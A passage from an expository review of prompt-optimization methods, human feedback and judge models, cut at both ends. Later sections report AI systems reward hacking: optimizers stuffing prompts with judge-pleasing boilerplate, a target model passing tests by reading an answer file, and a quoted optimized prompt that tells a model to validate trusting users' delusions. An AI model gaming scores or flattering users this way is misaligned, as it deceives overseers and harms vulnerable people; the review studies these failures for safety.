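| Start | 0.408 | |
| 1 | 0.517 | +0.109 |
| 2 | 0.528 | +0.011 |
| 3 | 0.554 | +0.026 |
| 4 | 0.570 | +0.016 |
| 5 | 0.576 | +0.006 |
| 6 | 0.583 | +0.007 |
| 7 | 0.591 | +0.008 |
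| 8 | 0.588 | −0.003 |

The first round produced about 60% of the improvement up to the peak. The next six rounds added an average of 0.012 each, or about a quarter of a comment out of 20. Lee and Kahng suggest that early rounds fixed the simple problems and that the remaining ones involved comments close to the boundaries of each reviewer's policy. A real reviewer might see a different curve, because changing the policy along the way creates new mistakes to fix.

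The remaining mismatch is large for a task with only two verdicts. A coin toss would score 0.5, and the loop started below that and ended not far above it. Some of the disagreement comes from the simulation, since the model that sorted comments into categories for the reviewers' rules was right only 89% of the time. The test was also deliberately hard, with eight borderline comments among the 20.

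### Sixteen people and their own labels

Lee and Kahng then asked 16 people, recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea, to write one moderation prompt with the full system and another with a plain editor, in which they invented their own test comments and revised the prompt without suggestions. Participants had up to ten minutes with each tool and afterwards labelled 20 held-out comments according to their own policy.

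The researchers compared those labels with the target model's verdicts using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the model's flagged comments that the participant would also flag. Recall (R) is the share of the comments the participant would flag that the model also flags.

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Average F1 was 0.56 with the plain editor and 0.69 with the full system, a statistically significant difference. If a participant and the model each flagged ten comments, an F1 of 0.69 would mean that they agreed on about seven. The model would hide about three comments that the participant wanted to keep, and show about three that the participant wanted to hide.

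Prompts made with the full system averaged 111 words, against 81 with the plain editor, and nine of the 16 included concrete examples, compared with two from the plain editor. People saved about the same number of versions with either tool. With the plain editor, four participants' final prompts produced the same verdict as the original on all 20 held-out comments.

The study compared having all the features with having none, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from giving reasons. Participants found model-suggested reasons useful because their own were hard to put into words. But a reviewer who picks the more plausible of two suggested reasons may adopt a rule that played no part in the original verdict.

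### Promptimizer, and the gap between preference and performance

Wang and colleagues give the prompt a fixed structure so that people can follow each change. A Promptimizer filter has a general description, a list of things to catch, a list of things not to catch, and four examples. When the filter makes mistakes, a model explains why each one happened, and a program groups similar explanations into *failure patterns*. For each pattern, the writer model may add or edit an item on either list, but it may not rewrite the whole prompt. The user can work on a failure pattern or on a single mistake that seems important.

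In a lab study, 16 students from universities in the United States and Britain compared Promptimizer with ProTeGi, the automatic method from Pryzant and colleagues. Each participant chose comments about politics or food and labelled 200 of them, 100 of which the researchers kept for the final test. Participants then made three refinements with Promptimizer, while ProTeGi ran for three rounds from the same starting filter.

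All 16 preferred Promptimizer. They found its changes easier to understand and believed that it improved their filters more. On the test comments, however, there was almost no difference: average F1 was 0.756 with Promptimizer and 0.749 with ProTeGi, and accuracy was 0.638 and 0.630. (The published F1 scores are probably wrong, since the average precision and recall given alongside them would allow an average F1 of no more than about 0.66. But the two methods come out close on all four measures.)

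People liked having control, but it didn't measurably improve the result. Wang and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants were only imagining that they managed a channel, and some fixed only the first mistake they saw. They may also have judged their filters by a few memorable cases, or valued them more because they had worked on them.

Another possible explanation is the timing of the labels. Wang and colleagues' participants labelled the test comments before they built any filter, so anyone whose standards changed during refinement lost points. At least one participant did change some labels. Lee and Kahng's participants labelled their test comments after using the tool, so anyone whose standards had moved toward the prompt's would have gained points. Neither study collected labels both before and after, which would show how much this matters. The baselines also differed. Lee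 and Kahng's system beat people editing without help, whereas Promptimizer was compared with an automatic optimizer that already had the participants' labels. Together, the results suggest that a guided loop is better than editing prompts by hand, and that a person's steering adds little measurable accuracy once an automatic optimizer has a decent set of labels.

Wang and colleagues also tried Promptimizer outside the lab. Ten YouTube creators, with audiences from under 500 subscribers to over a million, used it for three weeks through a tool called Puffin. They made 41 filters, 23 to catch unwanted comments and 18 to find interesting ones, such as video ideas or questions worth answering. One creator, whose channel covers natural disasters, thought he knew what he wanted to catch, but when he had to label examples he realized that his preferences weren't very clearly formed. Shankar and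 colleagues saw much the same thing in their sessions.

Six of the ten creators wanted to keep using Puffin, and most of the others had too few comments to need it. The deployment is weaker evidence about performance, because there was no other tool to compare Puffin with. It also doesn't show how often people would refine a filter if left alone, because each creator received $100 and had weekly tasks, which included making a new filter and refining filters at least three times.

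### Seeing the prompt

Systems differ in how much they show the reviewer besides the outputs. iPrOp (Li and Klinger, 2024) presents competing prompts with sample predictions, the model's explanations for those predictions, and an F1 score on labelled data, so the user can, for example, weigh readability against accuracy. Li and Klinger haven't tested this with people. In their experiment, a program always chose the prompt with the best F1 on a sample of the training data, and scores tended to rise over 15 rounds. This shows that the search works without a person, but the experiment didn't test what a person would add.

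ConstitutionMaker, an earlier tool by Petridis and colleagues, turns a user's critiques of a chatbot into written principles for the chatbot to follow. Wang and colleagues object that the tool doesn't use the feedback to optimize the prompt and that pieces of feedback can conflict. The forum's third prompt had this problem on a small scale, because the rule that allowed the complaint about Marta's summary also allowed the sneer about her sums.

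An older experiment on image generation suggests what can go wrong when a model secretly rewrites prompts. In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked people to recreate a target picture by writing at least ten prompts (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2024). Their analysis covers 1,893 participants, each randomly assigned to one of three systems. The first was DALL-E 2, and the second was the newer DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the user's words alone. The third was DALL-E 3 as it normally worked at the time, with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt before the image model received it. Nobody told the participants about the rewriting.

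Jahani and colleagues measured how similar each image was to the target on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. People using DALL-E 3 without GPT-4 rewriting their prompts scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2. With the rewriting, the advantage was only 0.0069, which is 58% smaller (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). When they read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

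The experiment also shows how much people contribute by adjusting their own words. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the full improvement. The other half came from the DALL-E 3 users, who wrote 24% longer prompts and kept refining what had worked. They learned this by trial and error, which depends on seeing how their words affect the picture. A hidden rewriter makes that harder to see, because a change in the picture may come from words the user never wrote.

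This result may not fully carry over to prompt refinement, because GPT-4 never saw the target picture or received feedback on the results, whereas a writer model in the loop gets the reviewer's judgment every round. No participant could see a rewriter's changes, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by bad rewriting from the harm done by hiding it. Jahani and colleagues attribute the loss to mismatched goals, since the rewriter favoured detail and attractive pictures over faithful copies. Showing users the changes wouldn't remove this mismatch, but it would let them delete the added details. Both models are also long out of date, and a current rewriter might well do less damage.

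### Effort and small samples

Explaining a judgment takes effort, and most people avoid it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) draws on earlier research into ChatGPT conversations, in which most of the usable feedback came from brief retries and follow-ups and little came from detailed critique. Promptimizer's users liked it but found it fairly demanding. Li and colleagues' participants spent less time when they could pick pictures without writing comments.

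One reply is that written feedback contains something a model can't supply for itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised their answers with or without the user's critique, and the revisions were consistently better with it. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS, the score rose from 48.5% to 54.7%. The gain is modest and concerns revised answers, not revised prompts, but it suggests that the reviewer's reasons are useful.

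Another reply is that the effort should depend on what the prompt is for. Ten minutes of explaining is a lot for one picture but very little for a prompt that will sort thousands of comments. One of the YouTube creators similarly said that extra control didn't matter for a filter that gathered comments to read, but that a filter that removed comments had to be precise. The systems also make explaining easier by drafting reasons for the reviewer to edit, although this brings back the risk that the reviewer will adopt a reason that isn't their own.

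The samples are a harder problem. Both lab comparisons had 16 participants, nearly all of them students, and Lee and Kahng required some knowledge of AI. Students who volunteer for a study of prompt tools are probably more patient with them than a forum moderator at the end of a shift. In both studies each participant used both tools, which makes small samples more informative, and Lee and Kahng's difference in F1 was large enough to detect with 16 people. The Puffin creators had real channels to manage, and Shankar and colleagues studied nine working professionals, which is enough to show that criteria drift happens but not to estimate how common it is. The longest of these studies lasted three weeks and paid people to keep refining, so there is little evidence on whether a moderator would still write reasons after three months.

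## The view that a model can do most of the judging

An automatic optimizer produces outputs faster than anyone can read them. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer that needed about 3,900 runs per task on average in one set of tests. At a minute per output, a person would need about 66 hours to judge the outputs for each task.

On the third view, the person should write the criteria, label some outputs and check that a judge model agrees with the labels. The judge model then judges the outputs in every round. This method still uses the person's standards but collects most of them before the first round. Criteria drift is an obvious difficulty, because a person who writes criteria once and leaves won't discover what needs changing.

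### How GEPA works

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) needs a starting prompt, some training examples, a limit on the number of runs, and a scoring function. The function returns a number for each output and, where possible, an explanation in words. GEPA splits the examples into a feedback set, which the writer model learns from, and a *Pareto set*, which only supplies scores for comparing prompts. It scores the starting prompt on the whole Pareto set and then repeats these steps:

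1. **Choose a prompt.** GEPA picks one from its pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. **Record some runs.** The target model handles a small batch from the feedback set. GEPA saves a trace of each run, including the model's reasoning and any use of tools.
3. **Collect feedback.** The scoring function adds a score and any text it has, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria.
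4. **Reflect.** The writer model reads the prompt, traces, scores and feedback, works out which instructions led to the successes and failures, and writes a new prompt.
5. **Test on the same batch.** If the average score doesn't rise, GEPA discards the new prompt.
6. **Test more widely.** Otherwise the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole Pareto set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the Pareto set.

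The choice in step 1 matters more than it may seem. A simple optimizer would always revise the prompt with the best average, but it can then spend its whole budget on small changes to one idea. GEPA looks at which prompt does best on each example. Suppose the pool has three prompts and the Pareto set has four examples:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
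| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.600 |

GEPA excludes C because A scores at least as well on every example and better on the first. It keeps B, despite its lowest average, because B scores far higher than the others on the third example. It then picks A or B at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each has the top score, counting ties. A has the top score on three examples and B on two, so GEPA revises A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. Across four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for a beam search like ProTeGi's.

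Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. For the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score over six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO raised it to 48.9, using 24,000 runs per task, but did better than GEPA on one task, a set of competition mathematics problems.

A good score is still necessary. GEPA's scoring function can use known answers, software tests or a rubric, but somebody has to supply them. Agrawal and colleagues note that human graders' written explanations can also serve as feedback in step 4. A moderator could explain their judgments of 50 comments once, and the writer model could learn from those explanations over many rounds.

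### PrefPO and the Prompt Duel Optimizer

PrefPO goes further because it can work without a scoring function. In each round, it draws two prompts at random from its pool and runs both. A judge model, which Singhal and colleagues call the discriminator, receives only the outputs and the written criteria. It picks a winner and explains what the loser's outputs lacked. The writer model uses this explanation to revise the losing prompt, and the revision joins the pool. The winning prompt stays unchanged because the feedback is mostly about the loser's faults, and the revised loser can overtake the winner.

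Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on nine reasoning tasks, with GPT-4o as the target model and GPT-5 as both judge and writer. When the judge could see the correct answers to 50 training questions, average accuracy was 0.875, against 0.873 for MIPROv2, 0.870 for GEPA and 0.850 for TextGrad. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Without the answers, PrefPO averaged 0.839, well above the 0.713 GPT-4o scored with only the question but only slightly above the 0.829 it scored with a ready-made prompt with three worked examples.

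The missing answers made little difference on six of the nine tasks, but accuracy dropped by 8 to 14 points on the other three. The largest drop was in identifying which person a pronoun refers to, and giving the judge more unlabelled questions didn't help. Singhal and colleagues think the judge couldn't reliably tell which outputs were better. Written criteria are enough if the judge model can recognize a correct answer, but a criterion such as "the answer must be correct" doesn't help if the model can't recognize one.

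The *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* measures this limitation. Its judge model compares pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling, and the program occasionally adds variations on the leading prompt. Among methods that need no labels, it had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 tasks. When two prompts led to different answers, however, the judge's reliability depended heavily on the task. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer 89% of the time on questions about tracking shuffled objects, but only 59% of the time on questions about recognizing a shape from drawing commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% and 87%. Better models will presumably keep reducing this kind of error where answers are either right or wrong. The same researchers also warn that the optimizer selects for what the judge rates highly, so it may come to favour the style the judge prefers.

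### How much the extra rounds add

Automatic judging is most useful if the loop needs many rounds. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) found that the loop often doesn't need many. They worked on a Microsoft chat assistant in which a planner model reads short descriptions of nine skills, such as email or calendar scheduling, and sends each request to one or more of them. The researchers' program showed a writer model some requests that had gone to the wrong skill and had it rewrite the descriptions.

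A single rewrite gave an average F1 of 79.2%, the same as ten rounds of rewriting. Descriptions that people tuned by hand scored 79.4%, a difference within the noise. A person took 120 minutes to tune one skill, while the program took 3.8 minutes.

On a larger collection of about 16,000 software tools, the gains in F1 were:

| Method | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 rounds | 4.24 |
| One rewrite | 4.45 |
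| Up to 10 rounds | 4.65 |
| Up to 30 rounds | 5.07 |

The single rewrite did so well partly because the writer model received all the available mistakes at once, while each round of the loop normally gave it at most ten. Thirty rounds added only 0.6 points. PrefPO also improved quickly at first, reaching 90% of its final performance on its instruction-following tasks within the first five of its 15 rounds.

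These results weaken the argument that a judge model is needed to save the reviewer's time. If one rewrite gives most of the benefit, a person can judge the outputs that go into it, and there is less need for a judge model to handle the next 29 rounds. But Zhou and colleagues' method used requests whose correct skills were already known, and preparing those takes work too. Sorting requests is also not much like writing. One careful rewrite might be enough for a forum filter, which does a similar kind of sorting, but a prompt for letters of condolence may have faults that appear only after the first ones are fixed.

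Zhou and colleagues also found mistakes that rewording could not fix, because two skills covered the same requests. A warning sign was that a description scored much better on the training requests than on new ones. More rounds then mostly fit the description to the training requests.

### True quality and the proxy score

A refinement loop improves prompts on whatever it measures, even if that is how often the model fails. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by rewarding GEPA for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompts still had to describe the task correctly. GEPA found one that mixed the instructions with remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most of its responses, the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of giving an answer.

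Nobody would reverse a score by accident, but a judge model's score can differ from what the reviewer wants in less obvious ways. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines two quantities that make the difference precise. For a prompt p, they are

J(p) = E[R(x, y)] and Ĵ(p) = E[R̂(x, y)]

Here x is an input, y is the target model's output under prompt p, R(x, y) is how good that output really is, and R̂(x, y) is the score it receives. E stands for the average over all the inputs and outputs to be expected in use. J is therefore the true quality of the prompt, and Ĵ is its *proxy score*, the measured score that the loop tries to raise. Their difference is the proxy gap, g(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p). When a revision p′ replaces p, it follows that

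Ĵ(p′) − Ĵ(p) = [J(p′) − J(p)] + [g(p′) − g(p)]

A higher proxy score can come from better outputs, a wider gap or both, and a loop that sees only Ĵ can't tell which.

Suppose the forum's target model has to give a reason for each verdict, and a judge model approves a verdict if the reason sounds right. Of 100 verdicts, 70 are correct. The judge approves 56 of those and 6 of the 30 incorrect ones, so J is 0.70 and Ĵ is 0.62. The writer model then adds a sentence telling the target model to quote the forum's rules in every reason. The verdicts stay the same, but the judge now approves 68 correct ones and 21 incorrect ones. Ĵ rises to 0.89 while J stays at 0.70, so the whole increase is in the gap between them. If the added sentence also distracted the target model into five new mistakes, J would drop to 0.65 while Ĵ might well still rise.

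A judge that gave every output 0.1 too much would still rank all the outputs correctly, as Wahi notes in a similar example. The damage comes from errors that favour some outputs over others, because the loop will tend to find prompts that produce the favoured kind. Raising the proxy score by exploiting the judge's mistakes is called *reward hacking*. The writer model can do this without intending to or detecting the mistake, just by trying many prompts and keeping those with the best scores.

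### Prompt hacking

Singhal and colleagues use the term *prompt hacking* for reward hacking that ends up in the text of a prompt. The target model reads the same prompt every time, so the hack affects every later output. They looked for it in 148 tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. In one task, the original prompt asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. In another, the user wanted a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, ending with a specified question. TextGrad's version of the prompt was 4,002 characters long and, among many other requirements, banned contractions, possessives and accented letters.

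A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts as hacks and 37% of PrefPO's. No person checked the flags, and some are false alarms, because the judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts. If it wrongly flagged that same share of non-hacked prompts for both methods, and caught every real hack, the true rates would be about 84% and 28%. The methods would still differ, but the judge may be more likely to flag long prompts, and TextGrad's were about three times as long as PrefPO's.

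Many of these hacks are also fairly mild. A user who asked for at least 50 sentences has little reason to complain about getting 65. The coffee-shop prompt is worse because it rules out ordinary English that the user never objected to, and the program that checks the last line can't detect the loss.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO hacks less because it revises only losing prompts, which gives one trick fewer chances to build on another. Telling the writer model to make minimal changes lowered the hacking rate further, to 31%. But it also reduced the share of tasks on which the target model met every requirement in all 20 runs, from 82.4% to 75.7%. TextGrad, which hacked the most, had the highest share at 84.5%.

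*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives a clearer case, drawn from several months of running such loops on commercial contracts and software. In some tests, the target model had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule, quote the offending words and explain the problem. A judge model compared the explanation with one by a human contract reviewer. The writer model revised the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of the terms the judge looked for. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the target model was no better at finding defects.

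This case shows that the problem occurs in real use, but not how often. The tests that scored explanations this way had at most 19 cases each, all the models came from one family, and Wahi can't release the system for others to examine. But rerunning an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a jump this large. With only a single overall score from the judge, the result would have looked like a great success. The trick was visible because separate scores, based on human reviewers' decisions, measured whether the target model found the defects.

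In another incident, a data-processing bug had labeled some faulty contracts as compliant. The target model correctly reported that tax clauses were missing, but its reports counted as mistakes under those labels, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This time J fell, although the judge had only applied the label it was given.

### Judges that miss the repair

Copied vocabulary leads a judge to approve something bad. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend studied the opposite risk, that a judge misses a real improvement. They took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about a model's answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a weaker one, Qwen3 8B, each revised every answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it.

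The stronger model's revisions fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it. For the weaker model, the rates were 53% with feedback and 26% without. Yet when another judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared revisions made with and without feedback side by side, it more often chose the one made without.

That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since both revisions may have fixed the problem and the one made without feedback may have been better written. The researchers therefore had a judge model check each revision separately against the feedback, and kept only the cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. This left 215 cases from the stronger model and 274 from the weaker one. The side-by-side judge preferred the repaired answer in only 34% of the stronger model's cases and 54% of the weaker model's. Ties counted as failures,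 so the judge didn't choose the worse answer in every remaining case.

The weak point is the selection. A model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions on the real conversations matched a human annotator's poorly. The researchers measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share to be expected if both sides had answered at random at their usual rates. On 63 real cases, kappa was 0.24. If the model and the annotator each said "fixed" 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they actually agreed on 68%. Quite a few of the "decisive" cases may therefore have been nothing of the kind, and the side-by-side judge may have been right about some of them.

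A second experiment is more trustworthy. The researchers planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, and simulated the user's feedback. Here kappa was 0.81. The judge preferred the repaired answer in 81% of decisive cases from the weaker model but only 55% of those from the stronger one. When it compared an original answer with its damaged copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. So it could detect the error when nothing else had changed, but often missed it when the revision without feedback had also changed the style and structure.

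The difference between the two models suggests that judges do worst on problems that a model of similar ability can't fix alone. Those are also the problems where a person's comments help most. Suppose the moderator explains that "Bless her, Marta tries" is an insult, which the writer model would never have worked out by itself. A judge that would also miss the insult may reject the revision that uses the explanation. The experiments tested revised answers, not revised prompts, but a loop that compares prompts by their outputs involves the same choice.

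### Calibrating the judge on human labels

The natural remedy is to adjust the judge until its judgments match people's. Wahi tried this with a judge that rated software on a five-point scale. On a set of 15 code directories that senior engineers had scored, the adjusted judge matched the engineers' ratings exactly 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, agreement was 51.9%.

The match rate fell further than it appears, because the 54 include the original 15. If the judge matched 12 of those 15 and 28 of all 54, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. However, people had scored only the original 15. The scores for the other 39 came from another model, which Wahi had tuned until it came within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, so errors in its scores may explain some of the disagreement. Close scores also counted as failures, and the judge was off by an average of 0.57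 points over the whole set.

Fifteen labels are too few to measure agreement precisely. Even if nobody had adjusted the judge to fit them, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. A team that calibrates a judge should adjust it on only some of its human labels and save the rest for the final check.

The effect of calibration also depends on what it changes. Wahi rewrote the scoring instructions four times, adding stricter definitions and specific penalties, but agreement on the full set never rose above the initial 46.3%. Wahi then made the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the instructions on what to value, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. The gain was five directories in a single run, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

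A calibrated judge can also become less accurate when the conversations it rates change. In *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), the judge rated conversations from a shopping chatbot for faults such as toxicity, and an optimizer kept revising the judge's prompt to match human ratings. The researchers abruptly changed the mix of conversations after the 214th. Before the change, one method had made the judge's average error 58% lower than that of an unrecalibrated judge. Its error was 12% higher after the change and 25% lower by the end of the test. All twelve combinations of method and judge did worse relative to the unrecalibrated judge after the change. By the end, all were more accurate than it again, though most hadn't regained their full lead.

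Recalibration therefore works, but Kleinkop and colleagues assumed that human ratings arrived immediately for every conversation. A forum that could collect all those ratings would have little need for a judge model. With only a few ratings a week, people might take much longer to notice that the judge was wrong.

### Strict and lenient judges

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, found that choosing the strictest judge available, in the hope that it will be the hardest to fool, can backfire. They used ProTeGi to improve prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions, with feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). They then had each judge score the prompts on 2,541 new questions.

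For all four target models, prompts refined with the lenient judge transferred better to the strict judge than the reverse. Their scores from the strict judge rose by 3.5 to 12.1 points, while scores for transfer in the other direction rose by 1.0 to 5.8. For three of the four models, the lenient judge's feedback led to higher scores from the strict judge than the strict judge's own feedback did. This may be because the strict judge's complaints had turned into narrow prohibitions in the prompts, such as a warning not to confuse one article of the criminal code with two others, while the lenient judge's comments had produced general advice on how to structure an answer.

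The study used only one judge of each kind, so it isn't clear that strictness made the difference. The lenient judge also came from the same model family as two of the four target models. No lawyer graded the answers, so the study compares two proxy scores and leaves J unknown. It does support refining a prompt with one judge and testing it with another as an inexpensive precaution. If the score rises with the first judge but not with the second, the prompt has probably been fitted to the first judge's preferences. Elganayni and colleagues found gains in both directions, which makes it less likely that their prompts suited only one judge. Two judges can still make the same mistake, especially if both give higher scores to polished writing.

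### Fixed rules and disputed cases

Wahi's own answer was to let fixed rules overrule the judge. Before a revision takes effect, a program limits the number of edits and new examples, searches for instructions to open files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still has the right format. A judge model reviews only revisions that pass. The target model then repeats the training cases, and the system withdraws the revision if the pass rate falls.

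The automatic checks intervened 13 times in about 50 rounds. In six of those cases, the judge model had approved a revision that then made results worse, once cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge had read each revision, but reading a revision doesn't show how the target model will respond to it.

One of Wahi's rules is to deliberately include impossible test cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The rule came from a faulty case that required the target model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of contract, which no sensible reader would do. In early runs the model still passed all 47 cases because it had found a file with the expected answers. Without access to files, it passed 68.1%.

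Fixed rules work best against faults that somebody has anticipated. An instruction to use words that the judge scores highly would probably pass all the rules just described, because it opens no files, doesn't change the format and raises the pass rate. A held-out set wouldn't expose it either if the same judge scored the answers, because those words would raise the scores there too. Exposing it requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the judge, such as human labels for what the target model was supposed to find.

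The remaining question is when to call in the person. In *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search* (Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues, 2025), people read what the writer model produces and step in when it is faulty. They correct the writer model's instructions for revising prompts, so one correction can improve many later candidates. A judge model takes over when nobody is available. Kleinkop and colleagues' system revised the judge's prompt as soon as the judge's average error over the last 20 conversations reached a limit. This reduced the overall error to 0.47 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.53 when revisions followed a fixed schedule.

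The forum would need the least effort if two judge models scored every verdict and the moderator saw only those on which the judges differed. This would be a good use of the moderator's time on borderline comments, but it would miss any mistake that both judges make. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that such mistakes may be common where a person knows something the models don't. The moderator should therefore also see a random sample of the verdicts on which the judges agree, without being told what the judges decided. The moderator can make mistakes too, but is less likely to make the same ones as the judges.

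## The view that a readable prompt is safer than retraining

The stock passage that fooled the judge in Wahi's contract system was in the prompt, where anyone could read it. If Wahi had trained the target model's weights against that judge, the same trick might have ended up in the weights, where no one could have found it by reading. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, base their case for prompt refinement on this difference, since the loop has to put whatever it learns into words.

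The usual way to catch reward hacking in a trained model is to read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Biddulph and Carroll think this leaves gaps. Some models answer without writing any reasoning, and a model can make a quick decision, such as whether to flatter a user, without mentioning it. A model that does write its reasoning does so one task at a time, so reading it can't show how the model will handle an unusual future request. And someone who finds a hack in the reasoning can't directly remove it from the model. With an optimized prompt, a person can read the text before the first real request arrives and edit it directly.

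A commenter noted that the work resembles *imitative generalization*, an older proposal in AI safety research. In that proposal, developers search for a written explanation that people find plausible and that helps them predict the labels of known examples, instead of training a model directly on those examples. People, or a model trained to imitate them, then use the explanation to answer questions that have no labels. The optimized prompt corresponds to the explanation. An important difference is that the target model applies the prompt, and it may interpret the prompt differently from the person who reads it.

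### Three settings with exploitable rewards

Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA and reinforcement learning the same three tasks, each with a reward that they had deliberately made exploitable.

- In the multiple-choice setting, half of the exam questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint where there was one and answering correctly everywhere else.
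- In the sycophancy setting, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, for example that their tiles were tracking them. Notes on earlier conversations showed that some users followed AI advice without question and others were sceptical. The reward favoured agreeing with the trusting ones.
- In the word-chain setting, the model linked words through common phrases, as in ROCK → ROLL → DICE ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then criticized its own chain. A judge model read the criticism and could reject links because of it, so the model did best by insisting that its chain was sound.

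They then compared prompted and trained models that hacked at similar rates, checking whether the prompts described the hack and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. In all three settings, most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack, while the trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently.

Biddulph and Carroll chose settings where a model can carry out all three hacks without reasoning about them first, which favours prompts. They note that hacking in programming tasks usually does show up in the chain of thought because it takes planning. Some prompts also caused frequent hacking without describing it, so a reviewer learns much less from finding no hack in a prompt than from finding one.

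### The sycophancy prompt

One prompt from the sycophancy setting shows how plain the description can be. It tells the target model to check the notes for how the user generally handles information. A user who consults doctors or lawyers, or checks facts, is "The Skeptic", and the model should "DEBUNK" the user's suspicion. A user who acts "without review" is "The Believer", and the model should "VALIDATE" it. The prompt supplies phrases for each case, such as "Yes, this is real" for believers. It also tells the model to give sceptics practical advice about therapy and believers advice about encryption and shielding.

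A reader can see what is wrong with this without technical training. The reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes showed that they didn't share the user's delusion, and very rarely showed that they treated users differently according to how trusting they were.

Even so, the strategy is mixed in with instructions about greetings, paragraph length and bold type, so Biddulph and Carroll also developed a way to automatically delete passages that don't contribute to the reward. It reduced this prompt to the rule for sorting users, the two kinds of response and the line about advice. A moderator with ten minutes to review a prompt would probably gain more from this step than from any other tool in the paper.

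Reading the prompt can also reveal faults in the reward. The optimized prompts often sent sceptical users to mental health professionals because the reward for those users included a point for suggesting that they talk to a human. Before training a model, a developer could run the loop, read which exploits the prompt describes, and fix the reward. This is the safest use of the idea, because finding one exploit is useful even if the prompt leaves others out.

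### Prompt sanitization

*Prompt sanitization* means deleting the passages of an optimized prompt that call for unwanted behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model to do this, though they expect that a person could do it too, since each run of the loop ends in a single prompt. After sanitization, the proxy score generally fell, the true score rose and the target model hacked less often. The optimized prompts had also contained legitimate advice, and at least some of its benefit survived.

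The shortened sycophancy prompt omits the sorting rule and the instructions for believers. The remaining instructions are to answer that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology and stress, and suggest therapy, so every user now gets the answer meant for sceptics. That suits users whose ideas are false or speculative, but it would be bad for an employee who correctly suspects that the company is monitoring their laptop. Deleting the bad half of a conditional rule makes the other half unconditional, so a reviewer still needs to reread what is left as a new prompt.

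In a few cases, hacking decreased after sanitization but didn't stop. The model that did the deleting had removed the main description of the hack and left behind what Biddulph and Carroll call "remnants". Some were examples of the unwanted behaviour, which a careful reader could catch. Others looked harmless:

- Some hints in the multiple-choice setting took the form of a fake Python script that seemed to grade the answer. A sentence calling the target model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.
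- In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

Neither sentence asks for anything wrong. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably notice the parts that look odd and consider whether they might be hacks. That seems right for the grading script, which doesn't belong in an exam prompt. The jargon line is harder to spot because it reads like a style preference. A reviewer could test such a line by running the target model with and without it, but that means judging the outputs, when reading the prompt was supposed to be enough.

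### What the prompt leaves out

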